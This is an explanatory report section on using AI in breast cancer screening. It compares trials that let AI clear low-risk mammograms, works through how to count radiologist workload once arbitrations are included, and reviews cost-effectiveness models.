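A programme could go further and let AI clear the lowest-risk mammograms by itself. The Danish region considered this before it adopted AI. Vejborg describes a simulation on 114,421 old screens in which AI alone cleared the low scores, two radiologists read the middle range, and women with extremely high scores were recalled directly. Sensitivity was 69.7%, compared with 70.8% for the radiologists, and false alarms fell by 25%. When AI read every mammogram alone, with its sensitivity matched to the radiologists', false alarms rose from 2,107 to 5,825. The region chose a more cautious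 arrangement in which a radiologist reads every mammogram and no score leads directly to recall.

A Spanish trial has since tested the idea on current mammograms. Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, reports that the trial included 31,301 women screened between 2022 and 2024. In the AI strategy, Transpara cleared mammograms that scored below 8 without a human reading them, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. This strategy found 7.3 cancers per thousand women, compared with 6.3 for ordinary double reading. Recall rose from 4.8% to 5.5%.

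That is about 31 extra cancers for 220 extra recalls, or about seven extra recalls for each extra cancer. Both increases came from ordinary mammograms. Among women who had tomosynthesis, detection and recall stayed about the same.

According to BiotechHunter's *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs*, a copy of the trial's registration, the researchers applied both strategies to the same women. Two radiologists therefore read the low-risk mammograms as part of the standard strategy and could catch cancers that the AI had missed. This was a sensible precaution, but it means that the trial, like the one in Stockholm, cannot show how many interval cancers would follow if nobody read those mammograms. Although the AI strategy found more cancers in total, it could also have missed some that the standard strategy found. As in MASAI, the radiologists in the AI strategy had AI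 support, so the gain in detection is little evidence of whether it is safe to leave the other mammograms unread.

The Danish and German services show what human readers still find among mammograms that AI considers low-risk.

| | Copenhagen, low scores | Germany, tagged normal (AI group) |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 53,438 | 154,891 |
| Human readers | One | Two |
| Women recalled | 215 | 1,905 |
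| Cancers found | 14 | 20 |
| Cancers per 1,000 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Share of recalled women with cancer | 6.5% | 1.0% |

In Copenhagen, a radiologist would have to read about 3,800 low-risk mammograms to find one cancer. In Germany, leaving the tagged mammograms unread would have missed 20 of the AI group's 1,679 cancers and spared 1,885 healthy women a recall. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and recall 15.0% lower. These results make a second human reading of low-risk mammograms hard to justify, and even the first is open to question.

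There are good reasons to keep the first human reader. A woman may report a lump at her screening visit, and in MASAI the radiologists could recall her for that even if her mammogram was not suspicious. An AI score does not reflect symptoms, so a service that left some mammograms unread would need another way to act on reported symptoms. It would also lose its main protection against an AI fault, because no one would notice if the software began to clear obvious cancers. Radiologists could reduce that risk by reading a random sample of the low-risk mammograms, but the sample would have to be very large to detect a small rise in missed cancers.

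Jessie Gommers, who led MASAI's final analysis, said that a radiologist should do the reading, with support from AI (HealthDay, *AI-Assisted Mammograms Catch More Hard-To-Detect Breast Cancers, Clinical Trial Shows*).

Better software may weaken the case for having a radiologist read low-risk mammograms. All 14 of the Danish cancers were new or had changed since the woman's last mammogram, which was available to the radiologist but not to the AI. The German AI uses earlier images when they are available, and radiologists found half as many cancers per thousand among the mammograms it had tagged as normal. The two programmes differ in too many other ways for this to prove much, but a service that wants to leave low-risk mammograms unread should probably start with an AI that can compare them with earlier ones.

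## Counting the work saved

Replacing one of two human readers with AI roughly halves the number of human readings, but it saves less than half of the work. This is because AI and a human reader usually disagree more often than two human readers do, and arbitrating a disagreement takes longer than a reading.

### Adding readings and arbitrations together

To combine the two kinds of work, count each arbitration as the number of ordinary readings that would take the same time:

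total work = human readings + k × arbitrations

Here k is the total working time for one arbitration divided by the time for one reading. If a reading takes 30 seconds and two people spend 75 seconds each on an arbitration, k is 5.

Kelly and colleagues used k = 5 to estimate what would happen if AI replaced the second reader at five British services.

| | Two human readers | One human reader plus AI | Change |
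|---|---|---|---|
| Human readings | 249,916 | 133,943 | −46% |
| Arbitrations | 7,740 | 12,408 | +60% |
| Total work, in readings | 288,616 | 195,983 | −32% |

With two human readers, for example, the total is 249,916 + 5 × 7,740 = 288,616. Readings fell by slightly less than half because the AI could not process about 9,000 women's mammograms, which still needed two human readers.

The AI removed 115,973 readings and added 4,668 arbitrations, so an arbitration would have to take about 25 times as long as a reading (115,973 ÷ 4,668) to cancel the saving. In the Stockholm trial by Dembrower and colleagues, one radiologist plus AI needed 55,581 fewer readings and 868 more consensus discussions than two radiologists, so a discussion would have to take about 64 times as long as a reading. Arbitration is very unlikely to take that long at either place, so the change almost certainly saves time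 overall, though how much is less certain.

### How long an arbitration takes

The value of 5 comes from a British study published in 2005, in which arbitrations averaged 132 seconds and single readings 25. Newer figures vary considerably. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports that readings in Aberdeen average 30 to 60 seconds and arbitrations 60 to 120 seconds, so k is about 2 with one arbitrator.

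In Norway, a consensus discussion takes 132 seconds on average and occupies two or three radiologists. With the mean reading time of 41 seconds reported in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, a discussion takes about 8 times as much radiologist time as one reading, so k is about 8. To avoid understating the work, that study's estimates use one minute for a reading and five minutes for a discussion among 2.5 radiologists, which makes k 12.5.

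The next table applies these values to four sets of results, including those from the two London centres that Warren and colleagues studied. Only the first column of savings includes mammograms that the AI could not read.

| Value of k | Five British services | London, disagreements arbitrated | London, every flag arbitrated | Stockholm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 43% | 43% | 45% |
| 5 | 32% | 33% | 34% | 39% |
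| 8 | 25% | 24% | 27% | 34% |
| 12.5 | 17% | 13% | 20% | 28% |
| Break-even k | 25 | 18 | 40 | 64 |

A service can settle much of this uncertainty by timing a few dozen of its own arbitrations, as long as it counts the time of everyone who takes part.

The extra arbitrations that AI causes may be quicker than usual, as most of the AI rechecks in Aberdeen were. If so, using a k measured on disagreements between human readers overstates the added work.

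Reading time fell 36% at the Stockholm hospital after it adopted AI, which gives a rough check on the formula. If that figure includes consensus discussions, the formula matches it when k is about 7.

### How the arbitration rule changes the count

At the London centre that arbitrates only disagreements, replacing the second reader with AI increased the number of arbitrations by 142%, from 891 to 2,158. At the centre that arbitrates every flag, the number rose by 22%, from 2,558 to 3,125.

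Under the first rule, a case that both human readers would have flagged needs arbitration if the AI clears it. Under the second rule, that case would have gone to arbitration anyway, so the AI adds only cases that it flags and both human readers would have cleared. The Stockholm hospital also discusses every flagged case, and its arbitration caseload rose by 21%.

The two London centres are more alike than the percentages suggest. Even with AI, the first centre had fewer arbitrations than the second had before AI. With k at 5, they save almost the same share of their work, 33% and 34%. The rule matters more if arbitrations are slow. With k at 12.5, the centres save 13% and 20%.

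Warren and colleagues report larger savings of 36% and 44%, although they also count an arbitration as five readings. They do not show the calculation, but dividing the net saving by the original readings alone, without the original arbitrations, gives their figures. At the second centre, the net saving is equivalent to 19,748 readings. That is 44% of the 45,166 original readings, but only 34% of the original work, which was equivalent to 57,956 readings. Leaving out the arbitrations inflates the percentage most at centres that arbitrate a lot.

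These savings also seem to leave out the 8.7% of women whose mammograms the AI could not read. With two readings for each of them, the combined saving for both centres is about 31%, close to the 32% from Kelly and colleagues.

Blinding probably affects the increase too. At four of the five British services, the second reader could see the first reader's decision, which tends to reduce disagreement between people. A service with blinded readers starts with more disagreements, so AI may add fewer.

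The AI's threshold can affect the saving more than any of this. In the invented programme of 10,000 women, which arbitrates only disagreements, two human readers do work equivalent to 21,700 readings if k is 5. Using AI as the second reader saves 43% of that work at a threshold of 70, 38% at 55 and 26% at 40.

### What the triage percentages count

The best-known workload figure is the 44% reduction in the MASAI trial. According to ecancer's *AI supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*, it comes from the 2023 interim safety analysis, which covered the first 80,033 women (*Augmentation or erosion?*).

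The figure follows almost directly from the trial's design. About a tenth of the mammograms in the AI group had two human readings and the rest had one, which makes 1.1 readings per woman instead of 2, or 45% fewer. The figure includes only the number of readings, not consensus meetings or how long each reading took.

The Danish figure of 33.5% is of the same kind. AuntMinnie's *AI reduces breast radiologist workload, false-positive cases* gives it as 38,977 of 116,492 readings. That total is twice the 58,246 women screened with AI, so it leaves out consensus discussions. Single reading saves one reading per woman, so 67% of the women had a single reading. The region raised the score limit for single reading partway through the period, so it probably saved more after that.

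Leaving arbitration out of the workload count may matter less when AI is used for triage than when it replaces a reader. In MASAI, a high AI score meant that a second radiologist read the case, but did not by itself send it to a consensus meeting.

A bigger problem is that triage removes the quickest readings. In the German study by Eisemann and colleagues, radiologists spent only about half as long on mammograms that the AI had tagged as normal as on those with neither a tag nor an alert. If reading times in Denmark differed as much between low-score and other mammograms, removing a third of the readings would save only about 26% of the reading time. The German radiologists could see the tags and may have read faster because of them, so the 26% is only a rough estimate. Single readers may also slow down if they know that nobody else will read the mammogram.

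The Aberdeen simulations include arbitration, but they count it as one reading for each arbitrator, however long it takes. Their main arrangement, which combines triage negatives with a recheck, saves 31% of readings with one person doing each recheck, 25% with two and 19% with three. These figures exclude the 10.4% of women whose mammograms the AI could not read. With those women included, the savings range from roughly 17% to 28%.

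In the table, "readings" means human readings before arbitration unless stated otherwise. The London, Stockholm and Aberdeen rows exclude mammograms that the AI could not read.

| Design | Change in readings | Change in arbitrations | How the saving was obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI replaces second reader, five British services | −46% | +60% | Simulated on old mammograms |
| AI replaces second reader, London, disagreements arbitrated | −50% | +142% | Old mammograms, with new arbitrations by real readers |
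| AI replaces second reader, London, every flag arbitrated | −50% | +22% | Old mammograms, with new arbitrations by real readers |
| One radiologist plus AI, Stockholm trial | −50% | +21% | Calculated from a live trial in which both radiologists still read |
| AI triage by score, MASAI | −44% | Not included | Counted in a live randomised trial |
| AI triage by score, Copenhagen | −33.5% | Not included | Counted in routine use |
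| AI replaces second reader when both clear, Aberdeen | −37%, with arbitrations | Included in the total | Simulated on current mammograms |
| The same with a recheck, Aberdeen | −19% to −31%, with arbitrations | Included in the total | Live recheck, with the rest simulated |
| Recheck alone, Aberdeen | +6%, with rechecks | Included in the total | Live |

Asking a second person to read disputed cases before arbitration can save more work than sending every disagreement with AI straight to arbitrators. In the simulation of 280,594 past cases described earlier, this rule added 35,199 readings and avoided 30,143 arbitrations, so it saves time if an arbitration takes longer than about 1.2 readings. With k at 5, this approach takes about 25% less work than replacing the second reader with AI alone.

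### Who does the remaining work

AI can cut a service's total work by a third without saving its radiologists any time. Kelly and colleagues point out that some British services let radiographers read mammograms but not arbitrate. In their data, the AI removed 115,973 readings and added arbitrations equivalent to 23,340 readings. If radiologists did all the arbitration but only a fifth of the reading, they would gain about as much work as they lost, and only the radiographers would save time. Such a service would need to train more arbitrators before introducing AI, or choose a stricter threshold.

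Reading screening mammograms is also a small part of a breast radiologist's job. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* reports staffing figures from all 16 Norwegian breast centres, which together had 70.7 radiologist positions and screened about 247,000 women in 2024. Two one-minute readings for each woman take about 8,240 hours, or 6.5 person-years at 180 seven-hour days a year, which is 9% of the radiologists' work. Replacing one of the two readers with AI would save 3.3 person-years, less than 5% of the total.

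This probably overstates the saving, because the measured readings were shorter than a minute. Consensus discussions took another 2.9 person-years, and assessing recalled women took 6.2. Much of the radiologists' other work is with women who have symptoms, and AI in screening does not reduce that work.

A small rise in the recall rate can therefore take up more radiologist time than a large cut in reading saves. The Norwegian estimate is based on an hour of a radiologist's time for each recalled woman. If recall rose from 3.2% to 5.5%, assessment would take 4.6 more person-years, which is more than AI would save. On the same assumptions, the saving would disappear at a recall rate of about 4.9%.

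AI can also save work by reducing recalls, a benefit left out of workload estimates that stop at arbitration. At the London centre that arbitrates only disagreements, AI led to about 140 fewer recalls, which would save about 140 hours if each recall took an hour. The 1,267 extra arbitrations would take about 106 hours if each took as long as five one-minute readings.

Licences, computer systems, local testing and monitoring also take money and staff time. The Norwegian researchers warn that some of this work falls to radiologists and medical physicists, who are already in short supply.

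### What it costs

In *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection*, Hill and Roadevin (2026) simulated women invited to British screening from the age of 50 and followed their costs and health until death. They took the AI's effect on accuracy from the Stockholm trial. They measured health gains in quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year in full health.

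| Compared with two human readers, per woman invited | Change in lifetime cost | Gain in QALYs |
|---|---|---|
| One human reader plus AI | −£31.07 | 0.00019 |
| AI alone | −£159.55 | 0.00009 |
| Two human readers plus AI | +£72.79 | 0.00023 |

The health gains are tiny. Using one human reader plus AI gains 0.00019 QALYs per woman, or less than two hours of healthy life. Adding AI to two human readers costs about £317,000 per QALY gained, far above the researchers' £20,000 limit.

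The savings depend heavily on the price of a human reading, which is £25.11 in the model. That looks much too high if it is meant to cover only the reader's time. At the model's average radiologist's salary of £113,962 and Norway's 1,260 working hours a year, £25.11 pays for nearly 17 minutes, but a reading takes a minute or less. Employer's costs and locum fees would explain part of the gap. The radiologists' share of the cost was also far lower in the southern Netherlands.

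In the model, AI costs £5.91 per screen, with £2.02 for the licence and £3.89 for computer systems, governance and staff time. At the same salary, £5.91 pays for almost four minutes of a radiologist's time. If a reading takes one minute and costs only the reader's wages, the AI costs more than the reading it replaces. Hill and Roadevin found that replacing a reader was still cost-effective when they doubled the cost of AI, but testing a much lower cost for human readings would be more important. The licence price is also uncertain because it is for a different AI system from the one tested in Stockholm.

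Other models' estimates of the benefit differ in size, and some differ in direction. Vargas-Palacios, Sharma and Sagoo (2023), in *Cost-effectiveness requirements for implementing artificial intelligence technology*, used retrospective data and found that replacing a reader in Britain with AI could be worthwhile if it was accurate and cheap enough. Lyth, Gialias and colleagues (2025), in *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis*, found that AI saved money and gained 10.8 QALYs per thousand women, more than 50 times the British gain per woman. Sweden screens women from age 40 and more often, but a difference that large suggests that the models are based on very different assumptions about what AI detects and how much women benefit from earlier diagnosis.

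*Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore* (Goh, Lim and colleagues, 2026) compares double reading with AI-assisted reading and with AI alone. Abella reports in *Is AI-assisted breast cancer screening cost-effective?* that AI-assisted reading saved money, while AI alone produced greater health benefits but cost more and caused more false alarms. In the British model, AI alone was by far the cheapest option, but the model relied on a trial in which AI alone led to 47% fewer recalls.

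*Long-Term Outcomes and Cost-Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence for Breast Cancer Screening*, an American modelling study, found that adding AI to tomosynthesis was not cost-effective. In American services, usually only one person reads each exam, so AI adds an expense without removing a second reading.

The shortage of readers is a stronger reason than saving money to replace one reader with AI. Hill and Roadevin cite workforce figures that suggest about a quarter of Britain's breast radiologists will retire within five years, and some services already send mammograms elsewhere to be read. A service that can't find a second reader may reasonably pay more for AI than it would save in wages. It should still use its own cost per reading in any business case, because the published savings may be many times too large.
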